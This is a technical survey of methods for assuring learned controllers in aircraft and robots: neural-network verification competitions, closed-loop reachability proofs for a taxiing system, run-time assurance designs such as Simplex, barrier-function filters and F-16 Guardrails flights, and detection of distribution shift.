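The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The 2026 report's acknowledgements include the Air Force, NSF and DARPA.

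ACAS Xu is now one of the easier sets. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT took less than 3 seconds on each of the first 45, which appear to be the distant-aircraft claim for each network. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 it solved. The newer tools could use graphics processors, so better algorithms don't account for the whole gain. In 47 of the 186 problems the answer was a counterexample, so solving a problem did not always mean proving the network safe.

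The number of parameters is no longer the main obstacle. α,β-CROWN, which won the contest, proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But those claims concerned small changes to particular images, and many ReLUs never switch under such changes. It solved only 38 of 60 problems in a set built from much smaller classifiers. The organisers had chosen those problems partly because α,β-CROWN had already failed on some of them.

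Another approach is to train the network so that a proof is easier to find. The software company Galois set out to do this for DARPA, and its project page, *Assured Learning*, describes a training method intended to make networks provably correct. Training for a stronger guarantee can make a network less accurate, as the classifiers in the hard set show. One network, trained to tolerate a change of 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 66.0%. For a network trained to tolerate 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

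Verifiers make mistakes too. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer attributed many of its invalid answers to a late bug. The winner had one penalty, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck had none and came second, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A clean record is good but doesn't prove the program correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance and catch a false "true" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

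Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would matter a great deal for aircraft, because a regulator could then trust a small checker instead of a large verifier. It would not solve the rounding problem, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic and the aircraft's computer will round.

### From one decision to a whole journey

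A proof about one steering command doesn't show that the aircraft stays on the runway, because each command changes the next image. Closed-loop reachability extends the guarantee over time. It starts with a box, meaning a range of possible positions and a range of possible headings, and repeats these steps:

1. Bound the network. Find the smallest and largest steering angle it could give anywhere in the box.
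2. Bound the motion. Put those extremes into the equations of motion to get a new box that contains every possible next position and heading.
3. Start again from the new box.

If no box reaches the runway's edge, the aircraft cannot leave the runway during that time. The boxes are always large enough, but they can be much larger than necessary, and the excess builds up.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft knows its position exactly and steers once per second. It starts between 3.0 and 3.2 metres from the line, with a heading between 0 and 0.5 degrees. The steering law gives angles between about −2.6 and −2.2 degrees. The strongest turn occurs at the highest heading, so the next headings span only 0.43 degrees. Step 2 calculates a span of 0.87 degrees because it combines the lowest heading with the strongest turn and the highest heading with the weakest, which never happens.

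After five seconds the computed box is almost 1 metre wide and covers nearly 6 degrees of heading, although the real paths are still within 0.2 metres and 0.35 degrees of one another. A few seconds later the box would reach the edge of the runway, and the proof would fail even though the aircraft was heading safely back to the line. Errors of this kind cause false alarms, but they never make an unsafe aircraft pass the proof.

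Sydney Katz and colleagues limited the growth by dividing the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They bounded the steering separately for each of the 16,384 cells, then marked every cell that the aircraft could enter next. Small cells allow few impossible combinations, although rounding outwards to whole cells adds some error. The computation is manageable because only two numbers are needed to describe the taxiing aircraft. A vehicle described by four numbers would require 268 million cells at the same resolution.

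Analysing several time steps together also helps, because it preserves the link between heading and steering from one step to the next. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) does this by joining the repeated steps into one larger network, which is harder to verify.

A third method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the vehicle, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step from every state in a region, the vehicle must settle down, however long it runs, so the proof doesn't need to follow its path step by step. One VNN-COMP problem set tests such proofs on a simulated quadrotor drone. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and the property held in 68 of them. But the simulation's equations of motion are a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs don't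 cover any difference between the approximation and a real drone.

### The proof about the taxiing system

The miniature TaxiNet takes 128 pixels as input, far too many to divide into a grid. Sydney Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by training a generative model, a network that produces images, on 10,000 flight simulator images until it could draw a plausible runway view for a given position and heading. Two extra inputs accounted for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash was in view. They then connected this generator to the steering network. The combined network outputs estimates that determine the steering angle, and it takes only four numbers as input, few enough for existing verifiers to handle.

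The first generator was too complicated for the verifier, even with the miniature network's small grey images, so the team trained a simpler network to reproduce the generator's images. This simpler network has about 1,000 ReLUs, compared with 32 in the steering network, so most of the verifier's work is on image generation.

The analysis proved that, in closed loop, an aircraft starting anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. It could not rule out the aircraft leaving the runway if it started close to the edge and pointing outwards. In some of those cases there is probably no time to turn.

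The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, which make up the set $X$, so it does not apply to anything else the real camera might record. The training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of runway starting about 300 metres along it, well short of the crossing where Fremont and colleagues saw the aircraft veer off. Sydney Katz's team also left other weather and times of day for later work, so the proof does not cover the moving afternoon shadows that had caused trouble.

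The generator produced odd images near the limits of its two extra inputs, so the team cut the range of those inputs from ±1 to ±0.8. This shrank the set further, and the proof covers only the smaller set.

To find out how much the generator missed, the researchers measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest one it could produce. A distance of 1 equals one pixel changing from white to black. The chosen generator came close to most of the pictures, and its worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. A rejected generator had left out whole sections of the centreline. This check helps in choosing between generators, but it does not show that the network is safe on the pictures the generator missed, because a network can respond differently even to a close match. The check also used simulator pictures, not photographs from an aircraft.

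The combined network is now a VNN-COMP problem set, and nine tools solved all 60 problems in 2026. One of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling, and its developer does not count its positive answers as proofs. Each problem is to determine whether the network stays close to a simple linear formula in a small region, which is only one part of a safety proof.

Verifiers can now also handle much larger generators. Another set of problems uses generators that produce images of up to 64 by 64 pixels showing a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance. Its largest network has 68 million parameters, and the best tools solved 20 of its 21 problems. Repeating the taxiing proof with sharper images therefore looks feasible, but the proof would still apply only to generated images.

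### Can anyone specify "safe" for raw images?

The main objection to proofs about camera-based controllers is that nobody can write down the set $X$. This is easy for ACAS Xu because distances and speeds have units and known limits. A proof about the taxiing system should cover every image that a wing camera might record, but no formula separates those images from other arrangements of pixels. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) acknowledges that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically.

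Many researchers have instead proved the narrower claim that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the output much. This property is easy to specify, but it does not cover the variation found at an airport, where a skid mark or a long shadow changes some pixels a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged.

A more promising reply is to avoid specifying images at all. Engineers can divide the system into components and write a contract for each one, which lists what the component assumes and what it guarantees in return. Collins Aerospace and its university partners made contracts of this kind, including ones for learned components, part of their work for DARPA. For the taxiing system there might be two:

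- Perception assumes daylight, a dry lens and a visible centreline. It guarantees that its estimates are within 0.5 metres and 1 degree of the truth.
- Steering assumes estimates of that quality. It guarantees that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays within 1.5 metres of it.

The steering contract can be checked with the equations of motion alone, without images. If both errors stay at their limits, the aircraft settles about 1.1 metres from the line (0.5 + 0.44/0.74 ≈ 1.1). Errors that vary from second to second push it hardly any farther. The 1.5-metre rule therefore holds with some margin, as long as perception meets its own contract.

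Showing that this condition holds is most of the original problem. No one can prove the perception contract for all real images, so the evidence for it has to be statistical, such as measured errors on a large sample. The error model that Asaadi and colleagues built for TaxiNet would be useful here. But a statistical contract supports a weaker conclusion. If perception meets its contract on 99.9% of images, and the failures are independent, about 3% of 30-second runs will include at least one bad estimate. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent. A shadow that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next, so bad estimates will tend to occur in a row, and consecutive errors are more likely than isolated ones to push an aircraft off the line.

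Contracts are still useful because they turn a vague worry about images into a measurable requirement and let an engineer replace the camera network without repeating the steering proof. But they work only for modular designs like TaxiNet, because a single end-to-end network produces no estimates to check.

So the objection holds against any claim to have proved a camera-based system safe in the real world, but not against proofs about the parts that work with positions, speeds and angles. For those parts, a proof is stronger evidence than any number of test runs.

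### Large learned policies and foundation models

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are very large networks trained on broad collections of data. Some robots now use related models, often with billions of parameters, that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The controllers in the 2026 competition are much smaller, with 275 parameters in the drone problems, 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network and 203,000 in the combined taxiing network.

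Foundation models also use a design called the transformer, which is harder to bound than a plain ReLU network. VNN-COMP includes two small transformers that classify images, with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification easier, and the claims allow each pixel to change by only 1 level in 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 claims. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This may be a real advance, but the designers had removed most claims that had counterexamples, so this set would rarely expose a tool that reports false claims as proved, and ACT received ten penalties on other sets.

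Defining safety may be a harder problem than scaling verification. A household robot told to "tidy the kitchen safely" has no precise requirement like the 1.5-metre rule, so even a much faster verifier would have nothing definite to prove.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers should stop trying to make the foundation model itself the trusted part. In the proposed design, the model interprets sensor data and helps build an explicit description of which objects are present, where they are and how they are moving, but it does not control the machine directly. Conventional software plans from that description, and verifiers check the planning and the contracts between components. When a perception component reports a pedestrian, it should also give the evidence, its uncertainty, how long the report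 remains valid and the conditions in which it is reliable. When those conditions fail, it should report "unknown".

This is a research agenda without experimental results. It has the same weakness as the taxiing contracts. If the model leaves a pedestrian out of the description, every later proof can be correct and the robot can still hit someone. Zheng and colleagues recognise that uncertainty and sensor noise carry over into the description. The agenda also rules out the designs that many robotics developers find most attractive, in which one large model turns images directly into movement.

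Nobody has yet shown how to prove the learned part of those designs safe in advance. Engineers can still verify a much simpler controller and keep it ready to take over. The design by Zheng and colleagues switches to such a controller whenever a monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

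## Can a controller that has not been proved safe be supervised while it runs?

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor overrides or corrects an untrusted controller when it detects danger. One form keeps a simpler, verified controller ready to take over. The safety proof covers only the monitor and whatever it falls back on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, points out that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers can also retrain the main controller without repeating the proof.

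### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. An advanced controller that performs well but has not been fully verified normally runs the machine. A backup controller is simple enough to verify. A switching rule chooses between them and must hand over control while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

Consider a warehouse robot that rolls towards a shelf at 2 metres per second. Its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. At speed $v$, with delay $\tau$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

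$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The robot rolls 0.4 metres before the brakes act and another 1.0 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. Doubling the delay raises this to 1.8 metres. If the monitor doesn't trigger the brakes until the shelf is 1.3 metres away, a collision is already unavoidable.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish these situations with two terms. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, which for the robot means every position short of the shelf. The safe set contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rule forever. For the robot, these are the states at least $0.2v + v^2/4$ from the shelf. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

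A common monitor design simulates the advanced controller a short way ahead and switches to a backup controller only if the simulation ends in a violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does not guarantee safety, because the monitor can switch too late. If the robot approaches the shelf at 2 metres per second and its monitor looks 0.7 seconds ahead, the monitor switches 1.4 metres from the shelf, just in time to stop. At 4 metres per second, it switches 2.8 metres away, but the robot needs 4.8 metres to stop. A longer look-ahead would prevent this collision, but for any fixed look-ahead there are systems in which a violation becomes unavoidable before the monitor can predict it.

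The monitor should instead check whether the backup could still succeed after the advanced controller's next action. Miller and colleagues define a recoverable set as a set of safe states that the backup never leaves if it starts in one of them. The monitor allows the advanced controller's action only if it keeps the machine in this set. Otherwise the backup acts, which also keeps the machine in the set. A machine that starts in the set therefore stays there, whatever the advanced controller does. This proof applies equally to the miniature TaxiNet and to a network with billions of parameters.

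A cautious boundary reduces performance. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 2.4 metres to stop. If an engineer sets the boundary for a wet floor, the robot brakes a metre earlier than it needs to on a dry one. In an extreme example from Miller and colleagues, the rule prevents the advanced controller from ever acting, although it would have been safe throughout.

They tried to reduce this drawback by using trial and error to train the switching rule. In simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, the learned rule often used the advanced controller over 50% more than two standard monitors did. It also never broke a safety limit, while the standard monitors sometimes did. In most scenarios, though, those monitors used the flawed look-ahead test, because the recoverable set was too hard to compute. One of them also used the advanced controller more than the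 learned rule did in two of the five scenarios.

A more basic problem is that the learned rule is itself a neural network, with at least 530,000 parameters. The safety theorem covers the best possible rule, which training may not find, and the evidence for the trained network comes from simulation. Using such a network to control switching gives up the main advantage of Simplex, a trusted part simple enough to verify.

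### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to the backup is abrupt and often means abandoning the task. Control barrier functions allow a gentler correction. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The controller must then always satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if some command always meets this condition.

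For the robot, let $h$ be the distance to the shelf, and let $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so the speed can be at most $0.5h$. That allows 2 m/s at 4 metres from the shelf, 1 m/s at 2 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. The robot slows smoothly and, if the brakes respond at once, never has to brake harder than 1 m/s².

An optimisation-based filter applies this condition to every command. It replaces the advanced controller's desired command $u_{\text{des}}$ with the closest one that meets the condition:

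$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

A safety filter leaves the desired command unchanged if it is already safe. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a filter, designed to keep an aircraft clear of other aircraft and behind a geofence, a boundary that exists only in software. The team tested the filter in simulation. NSF paid for part of the work.

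Molnar and colleagues warn that the basic guarantee assumes commands can be of unlimited size. If the robot's engineer chooses $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the robot may travel at 2 m/s until it is 1 metre from the shelf, then suddenly have to brake at 4 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver. The formal guarantee is lost if the command is capped, or if the safety condition is relaxed when no command can meet it.

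The backup-set method avoids this problem by simulating a manoeuvre that the machine can actually perform. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* uses it for the F-16, with this formula:

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \right\}.$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state the machine reaches $\theta$ seconds after the backup takes over in state $x$. The first term checks that after $T$ seconds the machine has reached a small set of states, such as standing still, in which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The second term is the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. A state is safe if $h_I$ is zero or more. In simulation, a robot that starts braking 3 metres away at 2 metres per second ends with 1.6 metres to spare. If it starts 1.2 metres away at the same speed, it ends 0.2 metres too far, so $h_I$ is negative.

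This defines an implicit safe set. The computer tests only the machine's current state, so nobody has to work out the set's shape in advance. This helps with the F-16, whose model uses eight numbers, because a grid as fine as the one in the taxiing proof would need about $7 \times 10^{16}$ cells.

Guardrails, the system that the paper describes, then mixes the desired command with the backup's command $u_b$:

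$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\, u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how late the backup intervenes. If $\beta$ is 2 per metre, the backup has about 4% of the control at a margin of 1.6 metres, half at 0.35 metres, and full control at zero.

| Design | What happens near the limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switching (Simplex) | The backup takes over completely | Abrupt, and often ends the task |
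| Optimisation-based filter | The command changes as little as the safety condition allows | A suitable barrier function is hard to find, and the basic form ignores limits on commands |
| Blending (Guardrails) | The backup's share of control grows gradually | It can start early, and the machine can oscillate near the limit |

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The most successful run-time assurance system, the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in autumn 2014. It monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered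 it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), one of its main design principles is to act only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up. This reduces the safety margin but keeps the system from interfering with missions.

The record of Auto GCAS supports using a monitor with a backup, but it does not carry over directly to neural networks, because trained pilots rarely put an aircraft on course to hit the ground. A backup that fails once in 1,000 activations would fail once in 10 million flight hours if a pilot triggered it once every 10,000 hours, but once in 1,000 hours if a poor network triggered it every hour. This supports the warning by Hobbs and colleagues that run-time assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller.

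### Supervising the taxiing network

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme paid for two demonstrations with learned components. The first, the subject of Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, placed Boeing's taxiing network under supervision. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline:

- The GPS monitor adds up the measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
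- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate than the camera, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and is the last resort.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and avoids needless stops on a runway. The team generated the selector and the command program from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, so that the network can resume control after a temporary problem.

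Cofer reports that the supervision kept the aircraft safe both with the network trained only on morning images and with another trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. He shows particular runs but gives no rate of missed dangers or unnecessary stops.

He also asks whether the monitor and the backup can really be simpler to verify than the network. The question is fair for the taxiing system, because if GPS and ordinary image processing can find the centreline, the aircraft may not need a network. One reply is that a monitor only has to notice large errors, while steering needs a steady and accurate estimate. However, the vision monitor also has to see the centreline, so worn markings could cause the monitor and the network to fail at the same time.

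### Supervising a collision-avoidance network

In the second demonstration, described in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023), a network plans a route around another aircraft. The team trained it by trial and error on about three years of simulated flight. It proposes 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds. The aircraft it guided kept a safe distance and returned to their original routes in 98% of more than 10,000 random simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the two aircraft had started too close together. The team concluded that the network should not work without a monitor.

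These results assume perfect knowledge of a single other aircraft that never changes course in response. Boeing flew the system on a Cessna 208 near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021. In 2022 the partners published an account of a flight test with run-time assurance.

Collins Aerospace supplied the supervision. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. Another program predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks their separation along each route and selects a route. This catches a bad plan before the aircraft starts to follow it. The demonstration cases included several encounter angles, a moving area of bad weather and an intentionally defective network. Cofer does not report how often the supervision succeeded.

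In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer says the techniques guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviour in the collision-avoidance system, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Such a guarantee depends on the predicted paths, and a few flights cannot show that the predictions are always good enough.

The network also had a fault that nobody had planted. It did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, although a verifier confirmed that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. Supervision is meant to catch mistakes like this, but at such close range the backup planner may also have little time left.

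### The Guardrails flights

The most detailed flight results come from the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points in five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet), load (0.2 to 4 g) and position (a geofence). The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn.

The backup determines how close to the fence the aircraft can fly. At 200 metres per second, a turn with a 60-degree bank has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres and puts 2 g on the pilot. A 75-degree bank cuts the radius to 1.1 kilometres but raises the load to 3.9 g, almost the whole allowance.

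Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and behind the geofence, including in a 10-minute run with repeated attempts to cross. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, so the reported 100% success rate counts small violations as successes. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The designers could reduce the bobbing by giving the backup more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

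The paper's introduction claims that Guardrails supervises AI flight controllers too, but in all 14 tests it supervised a human pilot. (Learned agents have flown mock air combat on the same aircraft in separate trials.)

There is less flight evidence for learned controllers and planners. Besides the collision-avoidance network, it includes Air Force Research Laboratory work on networks that inspect spacecraft. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used small uncrewed aircraft to stand in for the spacecraft. Learned agents also flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports a hazard analysis done before that flight, but a hazard analysis is a different kind of evidence from a monitor stepping in successfully.

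A good network can make its monitor harder to test, because the network may never approach a limit. The plan for a hypothetical Air Force flight test in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) therefore adds flights with a scripted controller, which can deliberately steer the aircraft towards the geofence or another aircraft while a safety pilot stands by.

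### What the guarantee rests on

The proof for Simplex assumes that the monitor's estimate of the machine's position is accurate. If the warehouse robot's sensor overestimates the distance to the shelf by 0.2 metres, the brakes come on too late and the robot hits the shelf at 0.9 metres per second. Errors can also grow with time. In the taxiing system, an error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured sideways acceleration would put the inertial monitor's position estimate off by 2 metres after 20 seconds, which is more than the 1.5 metres that Boeing's requirement allows. The inertial monitor is therefore useful during a short gap in the other signals but not for a long taxi.

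The proof also assumes an accurate model of how the machine moves. If the monitor is designed for dry-floor braking and the floor is wet, the robot hits the shelf at 1.4 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. Guardrails treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind. Its small load violations occurred because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. Engineers can allow for a range of possible models, but the safe set then shrinks because it must remain safe under the worst of them.

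The backup must also be available when the monitor triggers it. The braking calculation does not help if the brakes have failed, or if a software crash stops both the main controller and the monitor. NASA has flight-tested a design for uncrewed aircraft flying over cities, described by Ancel (2024), in which the safety functions run independently of the unassured autopilot. Independent software removes one common cause of failure, but the two systems may still share sensors, power or control surfaces.

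Finally, the safety limits must be compatible. Guardrails combines several limits by taking the smallest margin, so the machine is safe only if it satisfies all of them. Each added limit can shrink the safe set. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 180 metres of height while pulling out at 4 g but less than 80 metres at 8 g, so limiting the g-force to protect the pilot means the aircraft must start to pull out at a greater height.

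Some combinations of safety rules leave no safe action. If a forklift comes up behind the warehouse robot in a narrow aisle, stopping for the shelf breaks the rule about distance from vehicles, and continuing breaks the rule about shelves. Software can rank the rules, but people have to judge which accident would be worse, because that cannot be proved.

### When there is no obvious fallback

Run-time assurance works best for machines that have a simple safe action, such as braking. A walking robot in mid-stride has no such action, because it may fall over if its motors freeze. Even braking is not always safe, since a car is still in danger if its backup controller stops it in a fast lane.

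One reply is to choose a better backup. A walking robot, for example, can take a recovery step and then stand with both feet on the ground. The backup-set method suits this manoeuvre because it requires only that the robot end in a state it can hold. Hobbs and colleagues list two-legged walking among the existing applications of run-time assurance. But the recovery step needs firm ground in the right place, so the monitor also needs data about the floor, which may again depend on a learned camera system.

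Another reply is to limit the machine's behaviour so that it always has a backup. Suppose people may step out as close as 1 metre in front of the warehouse robot and then stand still. The robot can always stop in time if it stays below 1.6 metres per second. If they may step out 0.3 metres ahead, the limit falls below 0.8 metres per second. In a dense crowd, where someone could appear at any distance, the only guaranteed safe speed is zero. Designers can assume that people behave more predictably, but the guarantee then holds only if they do.

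Coordination can prevent some of these conflicts. *SAFE-TAXI* (2025) does this for several uncrewed aircraft taxiing at once. A central planner computes conflict-free routes, and each aircraft uses a barrier-function controller to avoid unexpected obstacles. The team tested the design in simulation and on a small fixed-wing aircraft. This approach suits an airport, where one operator can direct all the traffic, but it is much less useful on a public road.

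When no action is certain to be safe, a system can still choose the least dangerous one. NASA's city flights combined run-time assurance with real-time risk assessment, and either the software or the pilot could trigger a contingency manoeuvre. This is probably the best available approach for a drone over a city, but it lowers the probability of harm without guaranteeing safety, so its value depends on how well the system estimates the risks.

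### ASTM F3269 and a learning version of Simplex

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the basic design into a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269, first issued in 2017 and revised in 2021. It covers ways to keep an aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds when the aircraft contains a "complex function". Cofer's team treated a learned component as such a function and based the taxiing design on the 2017 edition. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls the practice and its predecessor the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

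Cofer describes an ambitious goal for the standard. If the FAA accepted monitors built to it, a manufacturer could update the complex function without recertifying the aircraft each time. The proof for Simplex partly supports this, because it holds whichever network is in control. But a retrained network might trigger the backup far more often, and the earlier calculation for Auto GCAS shows how much that matters, so a manufacturer should still test how often each new version triggers it.

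The military has its own airworthiness criteria. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) consider these difficult or impossible for a neural-network controller to meet, so in *Bridging the Gap* they built an assurance argument for a network supervised by an optimisation-based filter.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is funding a version of Simplex that learns. Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois leads the project, which also involves the University of South Carolina. Tucker writes in an article for the Illinois engineering college that the data-enabled design, DeSimplex, will transfer control between high-performance learned components and high-assurance ones. The team plans to estimate uncertainty reliably from data and hopes to experiment with electric cars and quadrotor drones by the third year.

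Learning could make supervision less conservative. A robot that measured the grip of its tyres could brake 1.4 metres from the shelf on a dry floor and 2.4 metres away on a wet one, instead of always assuming the lowest grip. But the grip estimate would then be part of the trusted system. If the robot had learned about grip only on concrete and then drove onto spilled oil, a confident overestimate of grip would move the boundary too close to the shelf, and the backup would brake too late.

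## Can a system tell when it meets conditions it was not trained for?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a component and the data it receives in use, as when a robot that learned about grip on concrete drives onto oil. Software can sometimes detect this shift. In simulation, detectors have caught heavy rain and misleading paint on the road, taking about a second to raise an alarm for the rain. But no known method is sure to detect every dangerous change, and a detector sensitive enough to catch most of them may raise too many alarms to be useful.

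### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Training adjusts a network until its answers are mostly right on the training images. It does little to control the answers for other kinds of image, but the network still gives an answer for every image it receives. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained a network to estimate a distance and an angle for a taxiing aircraft, using only images from clear mornings. They then simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The estimates were good enough until the rain started, then immediately got worse, and the aircraft left the runway in every run. The network continued to output a distance and an angle, with no sign that they were unreliable.

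The probability a classifier attaches to each answer can be misleading. The classifier computes it from the gap between its scores for the different classes. With two classes, a gap of 2 becomes 88% and a gap of 6 becomes 99.8%. Because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, the gap usually keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data in one direction. An input very unlike the training data can therefore get a very high probability.

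A supervisor that uses the same camera network inherits its errors. If the aircraft is 4 metres off the line in the rain and the network estimates 0.5 metres, the supervisor will not detect the deviation. It needs either an independent sensor, such as GPS, or a way to judge whether the estimate is reliable.

### How detectors compute a warning score

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image $z$ into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it as $\hat z$. It learns to rebuild the training images well and usually does worse on others, so the score is the squared difference $\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2$. The score measures how unusual the image looks, which may have nothing to do with danger. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled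 Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos saw the score rise when a simulated car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder rebuilt badly. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a related monitor for a taxiing prototype, which checks whether the compressed numbers are typical. The monitor ran in real time and flagged unusual images.

Another score is distance in feature space. Engineers train a network $\phi$ to map familiar images close to a single point $c$, and the score for a new image $z$ is $\lVert \phi(z) - c \rVert^2$. Computing this score took Cai and Koutsoukos about 2 milliseconds per image, while their autoencoder took 19 to 75 milliseconds, depending on how many reconstructions it made. The slowest setting could not have kept up with the braking system they tested, which received an image every 50 milliseconds.

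A third signal of unfamiliar conditions is disagreement among several separately trained networks. Five distance estimates between 0.9 and 1.3 metres suggest a familiar scene, while estimates scattered from −1 to 3 metres suggest an unfamiliar one. But five networks need about five times the computing power of one, and they can all give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same pictures.

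A detector can also forecast the safety measure. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) applies this approach to the rule that a taxiing aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The measure is $|p| - 5$, where $p$ is the aircraft's distance from the line in metres, so it is negative while the aircraft obeys the rule. The software uses about 9 seconds of history to forecast this measure for the next 3 seconds. That history includes the network's estimates and the aircraft's true distance from the line, so the aircraft still needs a reliable position from another source.

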